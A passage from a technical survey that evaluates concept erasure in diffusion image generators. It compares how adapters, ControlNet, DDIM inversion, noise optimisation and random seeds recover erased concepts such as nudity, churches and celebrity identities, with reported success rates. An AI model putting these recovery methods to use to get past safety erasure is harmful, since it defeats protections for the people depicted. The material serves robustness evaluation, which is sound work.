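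A failed recovery should also be compared with results from the unerased model, because some adapters carry over little of the reference image. When Chen and colleagues gave an explicit reference image to a different adapter, the style version of T2I-Adapter, the unerased model produced nudity in only 15.6% of images. A low rate with that adapter on an erased model would therefore not show that the erasure had worked.

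### Evidence from portrait generators

In portrait generators, an edit to the denoiser can be effective against image inputs. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, studied FastComposer, which encodes a photograph of a person with a CLIP image encoder. Their method, IREU, changes only that encoder. They reimplemented BIA, which edits the middle of the U-Net denoiser, for FastComposer and compared it with IREU.

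The table gives identity scores for the people each method was meant to remove. A lower score means more complete removal. People the methods were meant to keep scored between 0.52 and 0.55.

| People removed | Method | Photo used for removal | Other photos of the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | BIA | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| One | IREU | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Five | BIA | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Five | IREU | 0.02 | 0.15 |

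BIA's edit clearly affected generation from image inputs, although it worked less well on new photos and when removing several people. It did better than ESD-u, probably because it uses a photograph rather than a name to learn what to remove, but the tasks and scores differ too much for a direct comparison.

A company running several services can move IREU's encoder to another generator that uses the same original encoder. But a user who has the model's files can put the original encoder back just as easily. Research on this kind of removal is also limited, and *PIU* (2026) identifies only one earlier study that explicitly removed identities from generators conditioned on identity embeddings.

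### What an outline would test

ControlNet, by Lvmin Zhang and Maneesh Agrawala, lets a user control an image's structure with an edge map, a depth map or a body pose. It freezes the original model and trains a copy of the U-Net's encoder, the half that compresses the latent into features. The copy takes the map or pose, the noisy latent and the prompt as inputs, and ControlNet adds the copy's outputs to the features in the other half of the U-Net.

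An experiment on unerased models illustrates how structural control differs from an image prompt. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai, 2025) used IP-Adapter to give a car the features shared by a knife and a sword, while ControlNet held the car's shape with a depth map. At one setting, the image features made the car look metallic and sporty, while the depth map kept it a car.

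Filling in an outline should therefore be the harder task for an erased model, though the difficulty depends on the map. A detailed edge map with windows and a cross is nearly a line drawing of a church, while a depth map gives only the building's three-dimensional shape. The outline of a parachute might also fit an umbrella or a jellyfish, so a model that reliably turned it into a parachute without text would be doing more than colouring in a shape.

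No one seems to have published a test of ControlNet on an erased model, but the handover tests suggest that it would probably recover the erased object in models erased with UCE, which often completed the object from a rough layout. It would probably fail in models erased with gradient ascent, which almost never completed the object.

A successful recovery would still be difficult to interpret, because ControlNet includes a copy of a large part of an unerased model. One ControlNet variant has 361 million trainable weights, according to Ye and colleagues, about 16 times as many as IP-Adapter. The copy includes the original cross-attention layers. If the prompt contains "church", those layers can process the word through unedited matrices and pass a church signal to the erased model. An edited text encoder would block this route, since the copy normally receives the same text embeddings as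 the main model. For UCE and ESD, the tester would need to leave the prompt empty to block it, and the copy might still contribute something it had learned from pictures of churches.

IP-Adapter and ControlNet also work together without further training. A tester could supply a church's appearance through IP-Adapter and its shape through ControlNet. This would make recovery more likely, but less of the result would come from the erased model.

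## Tests that trace a concept image back to its starting noise

Inversion doesn't add trained weights that the erasure never touched, as adapters and ControlNet do. The tester takes a picture of the erased concept, such as a church, uses the denoiser to work out a starting noise that leads to it, and has the erased model generate from that noise. This works without a prompt, and it recovers concepts from models that resist nearly every text attack. But the noise has as many entries as the latent of the original picture, so it is large enough to encode the whole picture.

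### Running the sampler backwards

A DDIM step computes the latent z_{t−1} from the noisier latent z_t. Solving the same equation for z_t gives the step in the other direction:

$$z_t=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon(z_t,t,c),\qquad C_1=\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}},\qquad C_2=\sqrt{1-a_t}-\sqrt{\frac{a_t(1-a_{t-1})}{a_{t-1}}}.$$

If a tester could solve this equation exactly at every step, starting from the picture's latent z₀, they would end at a noise from which the sampler returns to the same picture. But the right-hand side contains the denoiser's prediction at z_t, the latent the tester is trying to find. Standard DDIM inversion replaces that prediction with the one at the previous latent, ε(z_{t−1}, t−1, c), which is already available.

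The error in a single step is small. With 50 steps, C₁ is about 0.95 and C₂ about 0.056 halfway through Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. If the substituted prediction is wrong by 0.1 in some entry, the new latent is wrong by only 0.0056 there. But the next step starts from this slightly wrong latent and adds its own error. After 50 steps, the noise may be wrong enough that sampling from it produces a somewhat different picture. In *TINA*'s examples, plain inversion with an empty prompt kept the layout of Van Gogh-style paintings but lost much of the brushwork.

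More careful methods reduce the error at each step. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) used Renoise, which refines the estimate several times at each step. *TINA* uses gradient descent to find a latent that satisfies the exact equation.

### What a prompt does to the trace

The equation holds for any prompt, so in principle a tester could use the prompt "church" to trace an image of a church back to its starting noise, even on a model that has had churches erased. In practice this often fails. *TINA* tested plain text-guided inversion on an ESD model with tench erased, and the fish came back in only 30% of attempts. The paper's explanation is that the erased model works against the prompt.

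In the earlier ESD example, the erased model predicted 0.2 with an empty prompt and −0.6 with "church", and guidance turned these into −5.8. If the tester traces the picture back with the prompt "church" but without guidance, and then generates with guidance, the trace uses −0.6 and the sampler uses −5.8, so the sampler immediately leaves the traced path in a direction away from churches. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are equal, so the trace and the sampler both use 0.2 at any guidance scale.

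In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt. For each of their ten classes, they took 150 pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.4, traced them back to their starting noise with plain DDIM inversion and regenerated them with erased models. In the white-box test, they also used the erased model for the inversion. The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the concept.

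| Method | Ordinary prompt, random noise | Inversion, empty prompt | Inversion, "image" | Inversion, "object" | Inversion, concept's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 70.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 74.7% | 47.9% | 91.2% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% |

With an empty prompt, all three methods came close to the 96.1% that unerased Stable Diffusion reached with ordinary prompts. Receler's adversarial training made no visible difference.

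Naming the concept in the prompt lowers the rate by about 35 points for ESD and Receler but by less than 4 for UCE. This fits how the edits work, since ESD makes guidance push the image away from the concept. If UCE's replacement text has little effect, guidance has almost nothing to amplify, so a prompt naming the concept behaves like an empty one.

The word "object" lowered UCE's rate much further than the concept's own name did, even though "object" had not been erased. Guidance towards any prompt can evidently make a regenerated picture drift from the original. Some of the drop for ESD and Receler may therefore come from this drift rather than from erasure. Weng and colleagues give no inversion results for the unerased model, which would help separate the two effects.

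These figures seem to conflict with *TINA*, which reports that plain inversion with an empty prompt is too inaccurate to be useful. With an empty prompt, EasyInv, a recent refinement of DDIM inversion, recovered tench in only 24% to 34% of attempts, depending on the erasure method. For ESD, it succeeded less often (24%) than text-guided inversion (30%), so leaving out the prompt was not enough by itself.

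The most likely explanation is that the two studies defined success differently. Weng and colleagues only needed a detector to find a bird or a truck somewhere in the picture, which is possible even in a blurry reconstruction. *TINA* counted a success only if an ImageNet classifier ranked tench above every other class, including other fish. *TINA* also regenerated its pictures with a different sampler from the one it had inverted, so even an accurate trace would not have led back along exactly the same path.

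### Noise traced on the original model

In Weng and colleagues' black-box test, the original model traces the image back to its starting noise, and the erased model only generates from that noise. Running the test with an empty prompt also shows how far erasure has changed the model's behaviour without text.

| Method | Empty prompt, traced on erased model | Empty prompt, traced on original | Concept's name, traced on original |
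|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 57.3% | 39.5% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 95.2% | 34.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 79.0% | 28.0% |

For UCE, it makes no difference which model traced the picture. The rates for individual classes also match to within 1.5 points, for example 98.0% both times for automobiles, and 91.3% and 92.7% for birds. The edited model must follow almost the same path as the original when given no text, as UCE's formula suggested it might.

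ESD loses 36 points. Its training loss sets no target for the empty-prompt prediction, but that prediction has clearly changed enough that noise made for the original model often no longer leads to the concept. The drop varies by class. The detector still found automobiles and frogs in 81% of ESD's images, but deer in 34% and trucks in 30%. Receler, which has its erasers inside the denoiser, loses 15 points. Spillover from text-based training therefore does occur. Here it gave some protection against a tester without access to the erased model, but none against one with access, who could trace the picture through that model instead.

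Weng and colleagues also repeated the test with noise traced on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the erased models were still based on version 1.4. The recovery rate fell to 78.1% for UCE but rose well above the matching-version rates for ESD (89.9%) and Receler (90.5%), even though the mismatch should have made recovery harder. The researchers suggest that such noise falls outside the region where the erased models learned to suppress the concept, which could explain the results for ESD and Receler. Failure to recover a concept with noise from one public model is therefore weak evidence of safety, since noise from a related model might work.

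### Reconstruction quality and the likelihood of the noise

A regenerated picture would be weak evidence that a model retains a concept if it came from a noise that the sampler would never draw. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, based on the hypothesis that if a model has forgotten a concept, no likely starting noise should lead it to generate a good picture of that concept.

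They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with up to six concepts each. Five of them (ESD, UCE, FMN, SPM and AdvUnlearn) appeared earlier. Of the other four, AC retrains the model to treat the concept as a neutral one, SalUn and Scissorhands find and change the weights that matter most to the concept, and EraseDiff treats forgetting and preserving as two linked optimisation problems. For each picture, the researchers used the erased model to trace it back to a starting noise, this time with the picture's caption instead of an empty prompt, and then regenerated the picture from that noise.

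They measured the quality of the result by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pictures. At 25 dB, the typical error is 5.6% of the full brightness range, and at 34 dB it is 2%. The mean was above 25 dB for every method and concept.

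For the likelihood of a noise z, they used the negative logarithm of its probability density under the standard Gaussian:

$$\text{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2,$$

where k is 16,384, the number of entries in the latent. A randomly drawn noise scores about 23,250, give or take 90. Noises traced from real pictures have a distribution of their own even on an unerased model, so the researchers looked at a ratio:

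$$d=\frac{\text{EMD}(\text{concept pictures},\ \text{random noise})}{\text{EMD}(\text{ordinary pictures},\ \text{random noise})}.$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution of scores into another. The ordinary pictures come from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A value near 1 means that the erased concept needs starting noise no more unusual than the ordinary pictures do. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate successful forgetting with a made-up case that scores 43.

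*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* reports a highest value of 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Its supplement lists this value as 2.43 and also gives results for the unerased model, which considerably change how the other results should be interpreted.

| Concept | PSNR after erasure (dB) | PSNR unerased (dB) | Concept detected after erasure | Detected unerased | Relative distance after erasure | Relative distance unerased |
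|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.7–28.8 | 28.7 | 96% | 96% | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.3–32.5 | 32.5 | 94–98% | 96% | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 76–78% | 78% | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9–29.0 | 29.0 | 80–86% | 82% | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Van Gogh | 27.2–27.6 | 27.6 | 88% | 88% | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Nudity | 34.1–34.3 | 34.2 | 100% | 100% | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |

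Erasure made practically no difference to reconstruction quality, whichever method the developer used. Quality depends on the picture, and is lower for brickwork and brushstrokes than for smooth surfaces. The relative distances also stay close to those of the unerased model. Parachutes score 2.17 even without erasure, perhaps just because generated pictures of parachutes differ from COCO photographs, and ESD raises this only to 2.43.

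Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that none of the methods truly erased anything. The table fits that conclusion, but it would look the same if the test could not detect erasure. The nine methods are very different, and other tests give them widely different scores, so a test that scores them all the same as the original model is somewhat suspect.

A weakness of the likelihood measure is that, apart from a constant, it depends only on the squared length of z. Any latent of length 128 counts as perfectly typical, whether it looks like random static or contains a faint outline of a church. The researchers point out that a latent of all zeros gets the best possible score but generates a poor picture. They therefore compare distributions rather than rely on the score alone, but this comparison also uses only lengths.

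The ratio can also hide damage. On the nudity models from EraseDiff and Scissorhands, the noises for ordinary photographs lay 14 and 12 times as far from random noise as on the unerased model, and the noises for the erased concept lay about 5 and 7 times as far. Both models needed unusual noises for everything, but dividing one distance by the other gave values of 0.54 and 0.80, which look reassuring.

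Two extensions add little. With a different inversion method, reconstructions of nudity were worse, at 27 to 30 dB, but the relative distances stayed between 0.78 and 1.16. On FLUX, a newer transformer model, parachute reconstructions measured 34.0 dB both before and after erasure with a version of UCE. Other researchers had already found that this version does not erase well, so a different result was unlikely.

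### Many noises for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues show that the same picture can be produced from more than one starting noise, so a developer could not block it by finding one noise and retraining the model to produce something else from it. They find a latent for an unrelated photograph from COCO, adjust it until the decoder turns it into the target picture, and trace the adjusted latent back to noise. Starting from another photograph gives another noise.

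They did this for five pictures of each concept and found at least ten noises for each picture. The reconstructions are somewhat worse than before, at about 23 dB for churches and 28 to 29 dB for parachutes, but usually still recognisable. They found 1,000 noises for one picture of a garbage truck, using an ESD model with garbage trucks erased.

The average cosine distance between two of the 1,000 noises was 0.71, and the closest pair was 0.56 apart. This distance is 0 for two vectors pointing the same way and almost exactly 1 for two independent random noises of this size, so the 1,000 noises differ a great deal but are far from independent. They share a common component, presumably because they all have to encode the same truck.

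The researchers also found that the noises for a picture all lie at about the same distance from the noise obtained by inverting the picture directly, 152 on average with a standard deviation under 3, and they describe these noises as lying on a sphere. This is not very surprising, because two vectors of length 128 at a cosine distance of 0.71 are always about 152 apart, and such distances tend to vary very little in a space with 16,384 dimensions.

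The variety seems to come mainly from the decoder, which turns many different latents into nearly the same picture. Erasure does not change the decoder, and in the unerased model just as many noises lead to each picture. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it would be to block noises one at a time than of what an erased model retains.

### Correcting the trace without text

*TINA* combines the empty prompt with a more accurate trace. At each step it starts from the usual DDIM estimate and adjusts z_t to reduce the amount by which it violates the exact equation:

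$$L(z_t)=\big\|C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\big\|^2.$$

When the loss reaches zero, z_t is a fixed point, so putting it into the right-hand side of the inversion equation returns it unchanged. On the ESD model for tench, the success rate was 46% when the researchers stopped the adjustment early and 70% when they ran it in full. The successor, *TINA+*, also rejects noise with implausibly low energy. Its researchers added this constraint after finding that inversion could mislead them.

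The next table compares the success rates of *TINA+*, listed first, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which had the highest average of the text attacks in the study. The averages for each concept cover eight erasure methods, though not always the same eight.

| Concept | Average | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 91.7% / 57.5% | 86.4% / 76.1% | 92.4% / 23.2% | 97.5% / 25.4% |
| Church | 89.5% / 49.8% | 90% / 66% | 92% / 8% | 78% / 10% |
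| Parachute | 88.5% / 56.8% | 84% / 58% | 88% / 16% | 80% / 6% |
| Garbage truck | 79.3% / 39.3% | 74% / 32% | 80% / 8% | 66% / 6% |
| Tench | 75.0% / 32.3% | 64% / 46% | 80% / 2% | 66% / 2% |
| Van Gogh | 66.8% / 46.9% | 60% / 32% | 68% / 2% | 46% / 0% |

Inversion's advantage over the text attack is largest against adversarially trained erasure. AdvUnlearn and STEREO reduce the text attack's success rate to 10% or less on most concepts but leave inversion close to its usual rate. For three celebrity identities, no text attack on STEREO succeeded, while *TINA+* succeeded in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts. Textual Inversion, which depends on the text input, recovered tench from STEREO in 2% of attempts, compared with 66% for *TINA+*.

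The lower rates for tench and garbage trucks probably have little to do with erasure. Even with the unerased model, a classifier recognised only 78% of Rusanovsky and colleagues' reconstructed tench and 82% of their garbage trucks, compared with 96% of churches. For Van Gogh's style, *VisualErase* reports that *TINA+* reached 76% on the original model. In the *TINA+* study, it reached 72% or more against four of the eight erasure methods, so inversion probably recovers nearly everything it could from those four.

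This ceiling also explains why text attacks still do better in some cases. After FMN erased tench, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in every attempt and *TINA+* in 82%. After SPM erased Van Gogh's style, the figures were 88% and 74%. These erasures are weak, and a text attack can produce any image that the classifier recognizes as a tench, while inversion has to reproduce one particular picture.

STEREO's lower scores for objects and style do seem to reflect its training. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so it can again stand in for the original model. STEREO scores between 8 and 22 points less than AdvUnlearn on churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench and Van Gogh. In the failed Van Gogh attempts shown in *TINA*, the composition survived but the brushwork, colours and texture did not. *TINA* suggests that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style,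 and that a style is easier to disturb than an object because it is spread over more of the network. The second point is speculative, but the failures show that inversion does not always recover everything in the starting image.

The nudity result for STEREO is weaker evidence that *TINA+* improved on *TINA*. The success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.5%, which is odd because the main change in *TINA+* was an added restriction. Both percentages correspond to 115 successes, out of 142 pictures in the first study and 118 in the second, so the choice of pictures may account for much of the rise. On tench, where both studies report 50 attempts, the rate for STEREO fell from 72% to 66%.

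*TINA+* also works on at least one model without a U-Net. No erased version of the transformer model PixArt was available, so the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from it. Ordinary prompts then never produced a parachute, but *TINA+* recovered one from 42 of 50 pictures.

As further evidence of retained knowledge, the researchers examined the noises for four erased objects. On a two-dimensional map, the noises do not group by object, but the activations they cause in the middle of the erased network form four clear groups. The researchers interpret this as the network recognising concepts it was supposed to have lost. However, each noise leads to a picture of its object, so the activations of a network reproducing that picture should depend on what it shows. Without the same map of activations for a network that never learned the objects, it is hard to say how much evidence the grouping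 adds beyond the success rates.

### Traces that resist, and models that relearn

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) used inversion as a diagnostic, tracing pictures of erased concepts back through an ESD model and a MACE model and examining the latents along the way. The ESD model still encoded the concept, while the MACE model diverted the latents away from it. They conclude that ESD's forgetting is "short-term", with the knowledge hidden but intact, and that MACE's is "long-term", with the knowledge replaced by something else.

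This contrast rests on a handful of pictures, and *TINA+* contradicts it for MACE. On nudity, it succeeded in 93.2% of attempts on MACE and 86.4% on ESD. The optimised picture attack RECALL had also recovered parachutes from MACE every time, while the cruder REFORGE almost always failed. MACE seems to resist crude attacks but not more careful ones, so a bent path under plain inversion is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

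*Memory Self-Regeneration* is mostly about relearning. The researchers fine-tuned a lightweight adapter on a small set of inverted pictures and measured how much of the lost ability returned with ordinary prompts. This provides an independent check on inversion, although it is not an input test because fine-tuning changes the model. In the next table, 0% means that fine-tuning restored nothing and 100% means that it restored the original model's performance.

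| Method | Relearning: church | Relearning: parachute | Relearning: garbage truck | *TINA+*: church | *TINA+*: parachute | *TINA+*: garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 72% | 81% | 49% | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| SalUn | 62% | 85% | 51% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| EraseDiff | 51% | 52% | 17% | 94% | 90% | 76% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 8% | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Scissorhands | 2% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 84% |

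Methods that score high on one test do not consistently score high on the other, though they should if both tests measured retained knowledge. Relearning ranges from 0% to 85%, while all methods score about the same on *TINA+*.

Inversion and relearning give different results for AdvUnlearn because the relearning adapter changes the denoiser, while prompts still pass through AdvUnlearn's edited text encoder. Relearning can therefore fail even though the denoiser has lost none of its information about parachutes, so inversion gives the better answer here. Polowczyk and colleagues, however, describe AdvUnlearn's forgetting as the deeper kind, in which the original knowledge has been overwritten.

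Scissorhands is different because it changes the denoiser. Fine-tuning on pictures of a church should revive any substantial knowledge of churches that the denoiser still has, but it restored 2%, while inversion succeeded in 90% of attempts. The knowledge may survive in a form that this small amount of fine-tuning cannot reach, or inversion may not need it.

### Reconstruction without knowledge

It is easy to construct a denoiser that knows nothing and passes these tests. Suppose a network ignores its input and always predicts the same random pattern ε₀. Its prediction never changes, so the approximation in DDIM inversion introduces no error, and a picture z₀ traces back to

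$$z_T=\sqrt{a_T}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_T}\,\epsilon_0.$$

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, this is the picture at a strength of 0.07 plus the pattern at almost full strength. It has the same length as ordinary random noise, so Rusanovsky and colleagues' measure would rate it as likely. During sampling, the network subtracts the pattern and the formula scales up what is left, which restores the original picture exactly. The same network produces only static from any fresh noise. It would therefore get a perfect PSNR and a normal likelihood on a photograph of a church, even though it has never learned what a church is.

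No real erased model is this simple, but some come fairly close. Polowczyk and colleagues measured an FID of 233 for a model from which EraseDiff had removed nudity, compared with 17 for the original, so it had largely lost the ability to make realistic pictures of anything. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' test, EraseDiff's nudity model reconstructed pictures of the erased concept at 34.1 dB, against 34.2 dB for the unerased model, and the detector recognised the concept in every one. If the two studies used similar weights, a model can reconstruct pictures well without being able to generate good ones. *TINA+* found an extreme case of the same problem in a randomly initialised network.

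Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether inversion can reconstruct any picture, regardless of what the model has learned. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result using a model with churches erased. The model reconstructed the shuffled picture at only 15 dB, and the starting noise recovered from it had a score of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above typical random noise. When they put the reconstructed patches back in order, the classifier's confidence in "church" had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001, although CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10%. How well a trained denoiser reconstructs a picture therefore depends on how much the picture resembles what the model has learned to draw.

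But an ordinary image of a church, unlike a scrambled one, resembles other photographs. It contains stone, sky, windows and straight edges, which the model must still be able to draw for castles, town halls and houses. A model that had lost the concept of a church could perhaps rebuild an image of one from these parts, as long as the starting noise determined where each part goes.

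## Tests that search or sample the starting noise

Inversion finds a starting noise that rebuilds one particular picture. Two other tests of an erased model also use the starting noise. One adjusts a noise using gradients until the model generates the concept. The other generates images from many ordinary random noises, as users do whenever they ask for another image. Software produces each of these random noises from a number called the seed.

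### Adjusting the noise by gradient

IVO (initial latent variable optimisation), the attack in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the starting noise. It starts from a reference image of the erased concept, which the original model traces back to a noise z_start. Gradient steps then adjust this noise z to reduce the sum of two losses:

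$$L(z)=\big\|\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z,c)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z,c)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z,c)-\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_{\text{start}},\varnothing)\big\|^2.$$

The first term, the reactivation loss, is small when the erased model responds to the prompt much as the original model does. The second term keeps the erased model's prediction close to the original's empty-prompt prediction at the unadjusted noise, which is meant to stop the image from drifting away from the prompt's meaning.

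In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicts 1.0 for "church" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, while the erased model predicts −0.6 for "church". The loss is 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2. If adjusting the noise raised the erased model's prediction to 0.6 and left the other two unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

IVO relies on the original model for the starting noise and the targets of both losses. It also needs the erased model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack.

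### How much comes from repeated tries

The IVO study attacked eight erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 80 prompts for each of six concepts: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench, Van Gogh's style and nudity. For each prompt, the researchers used five reference images and generated images from the noise both before and after each adjustment. That gave 30 images per prompt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them showed the concept.

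Thirty tries would recover many concepts without any optimisation. If a share p of ordinary images shows the concept, the probability that n independent draws show it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a concept that appears with 1 seed in 100, this is 26% after 30 draws and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% after 100.

The third column below is the average of the values this formula gives for each of the six concepts, using the study's plain-prompt results. It is an estimated upper limit for 30 ordinary seeds, because the true figure is lower when some prompts fail more often than others. All figures are percentages.

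| Method | Plain prompt, one image | Ceiling for 30 ordinary seeds | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 25.2 | 90 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 79 | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 98 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.8 | 67 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| SalUn | 13.3 | 84 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| RECE | 8.0 | 60 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 45 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5 | 70 | 62.1 | 57.5 |

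IVO clearly exceeds the ceiling only for ESD, STEREO and AEGIS, a recent method designed to resist attacks. It falls below the ceiling for UCE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn. The study has no control that draws 30 ordinary seeds per prompt, so for most methods we can't tell how much of the success rate comes from choosing the noise well.

The clearest evidence that IVO does more than retry comes from garbage trucks erased with ESD. Plain prompts produced no garbage trucks in 200 images, so the true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. At that rate, thirty ordinary draws would produce at least one garbage truck at most 36% of the time. But IVO averaged 94.2% over six concepts, which is possible only if it recovered garbage trucks in at least 65% of attempts.

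Overall, IVO does no better than RECALL, which optimises a picture instead of the starting noise. IVO averages 73.8% over these eight methods, and RECALL averages 74.6%. IVO's images match their prompts better than those of any other attack in the comparison, but the researchers kept the successful candidate with the highest CLIP score and then reported that score.

### The contribution of the reference image

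The researchers also tested IVO with parts removed or replaced, on models erased with ESD. The full attack succeeded in 95.4% of attempts in this experiment. The rate was 90.4% without the reactivation loss and 92.9% without the second loss. Starting from random noise instead of a traced picture lowered the rate much more, to 60.8%.

The IVO paper does not report a run that used the traced noise without adjustment. The closest comparison is the black-box inversion test by Weng and colleagues, in which ESD models generated the concept in 39.5% of images when the prompt named it. At that rate, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 92% of the time. The two tests used different concepts and detectors, and five tries on one prompt are not independent, but IVO's starting noises may account for most of its success.

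The random-start result is better evidence that the gradient contributes. With five unadjusted random noises per prompt, the success rate against ESD would be at most about 45%. If the random-start version also used five starts, adjusting the noise raised the rate by at least about 15 percentage points without any reference image.

IVO's outputs retain some of the reference image. When the researchers compared image features from the vision network DINOv2, the outputs resembled their references more than unrelated images did, but less than the original model's outputs from the same traced noises did. Few of IVO's outputs were near-copies.

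Adjusting the noise may also turn it into noise that the sampler wouldn't plausibly draw. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in parts of 3D objects, adjusts the starting noise in a similar way. It reports that the noise drifted away from the Gaussian distribution and that newly generated regions became more distorted as the optimisation continued. It adds a penalty to keep the noise's mean, spread and shape near their Gaussian values. IVO's loss has no such penalty. IVO makes only a few adjustments, so the drift may be small, but the IVO study doesn't measure it.

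### Concepts that return with ordinary seeds

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested random seeds without optimising anything. For each of 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark, they generated one image with the benchmark's fixed seed and 20 more with random seeds. For the prompts that passed with the fixed seed, the last column below gives the share of random-seed images that failed.

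| Method | Fixed seed | 20 random seeds | Passed prompts, other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

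EAP is a fine-tuning method that protects the concepts most affected by erasure, and ACE constrains both the prompted and the empty-prompt predictions.

The first two columns are close, so testing one seed per prompt gave a fairly accurate average failure rate, but it was much less reliable for judging individual prompts. With ESD, 172 prompts passed the one-seed test, yet 7% of their other images failed. Since the overall failure rate was 12.8%, the remaining 28 prompts must have failed in about half of their other images. Failure therefore depends on both the prompt and the seed, and a single pass shows only that a prompt is probably one of the safer ones.

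Komaei Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting". Erasure does not cause the variation, since for some prompts the unerased model also showed no nudity with the fixed seed but showed it in 70% of images from other seeds. Erasure lowers the probability that each prompt produces the concept, but often not to zero.

These rates depend heavily on who or what judges the images. For ESD with 20 seeds per prompt, the detector NudeNet flagged 5.3% of images and the study's main detector flagged 12.8%. Human annotators, who saw images for 100 of the prompts, flagged 24.0%. The human rates are roughly double the main detector's for ESD and ACE, although the researchers say that the human judgements closely match their automated results. Both sets of results do show that erasure leaves substantial failures.

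Results were similar on newer models. After erasure, the failure rate was 31.1% over 20 seeds on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25.1% on FLUX.1-dev, again within about one percentage point of the fixed-seed rate.

### Rates for harmless objects

The object results use 500 seeds for each erased class, and an image classifier detects whether the object is present. The last two columns show the results of the repeated-sampling formula for churches.

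| Method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench | At least one church in 20 draws | In 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 8.4% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| ESD | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 41% | 93% |
| ACE | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30% | 84% |
| Receler | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8% | 33% |
| EAP | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4% | 18% |

The UCE rates for churches and parachutes are identical to those in the original UCE paper, so the researchers may have reused them instead of generating new images.

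When asked for a church, the ESD model fails to show one in 97% of images, but a user who requested 20 images would have a 41% chance of getting at least one church. The smallest rates are less certain. EAP's 0.2% is one image out of 500, which the classifier could have mislabeled, and a count of zero out of 500 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

More descriptive prompts bring the objects back far more often. The IVO study selected prompts for which the original model drew the object in all five images. With ordinary noise, these prompts produced churches in 27.0% of images after ESD and 56.5% after UCE, and parachutes in 10.0% and 29.5%. The models are separate erased copies, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference, but an erasure method's failure rate does depend on the prompt.

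Five successes out of five are weak evidence that a model will keep succeeding. Every selected tench prompt had passed five times out of five, yet the original model drew a recognisable tench in only 68% of the later test images. An erased model that passes five times may likewise fail on later images.

### Whether these seeds are close together

Komaei Koma and colleagues also argue that the seeds that bring a concept back cluster in particular regions of the noise space. They placed 4,000 noises on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together, and coloured the map by how confidently a classifier detected the concept. The original model's map has distinct peaks. Ordinary erasure lowers the main peak but leaves others.

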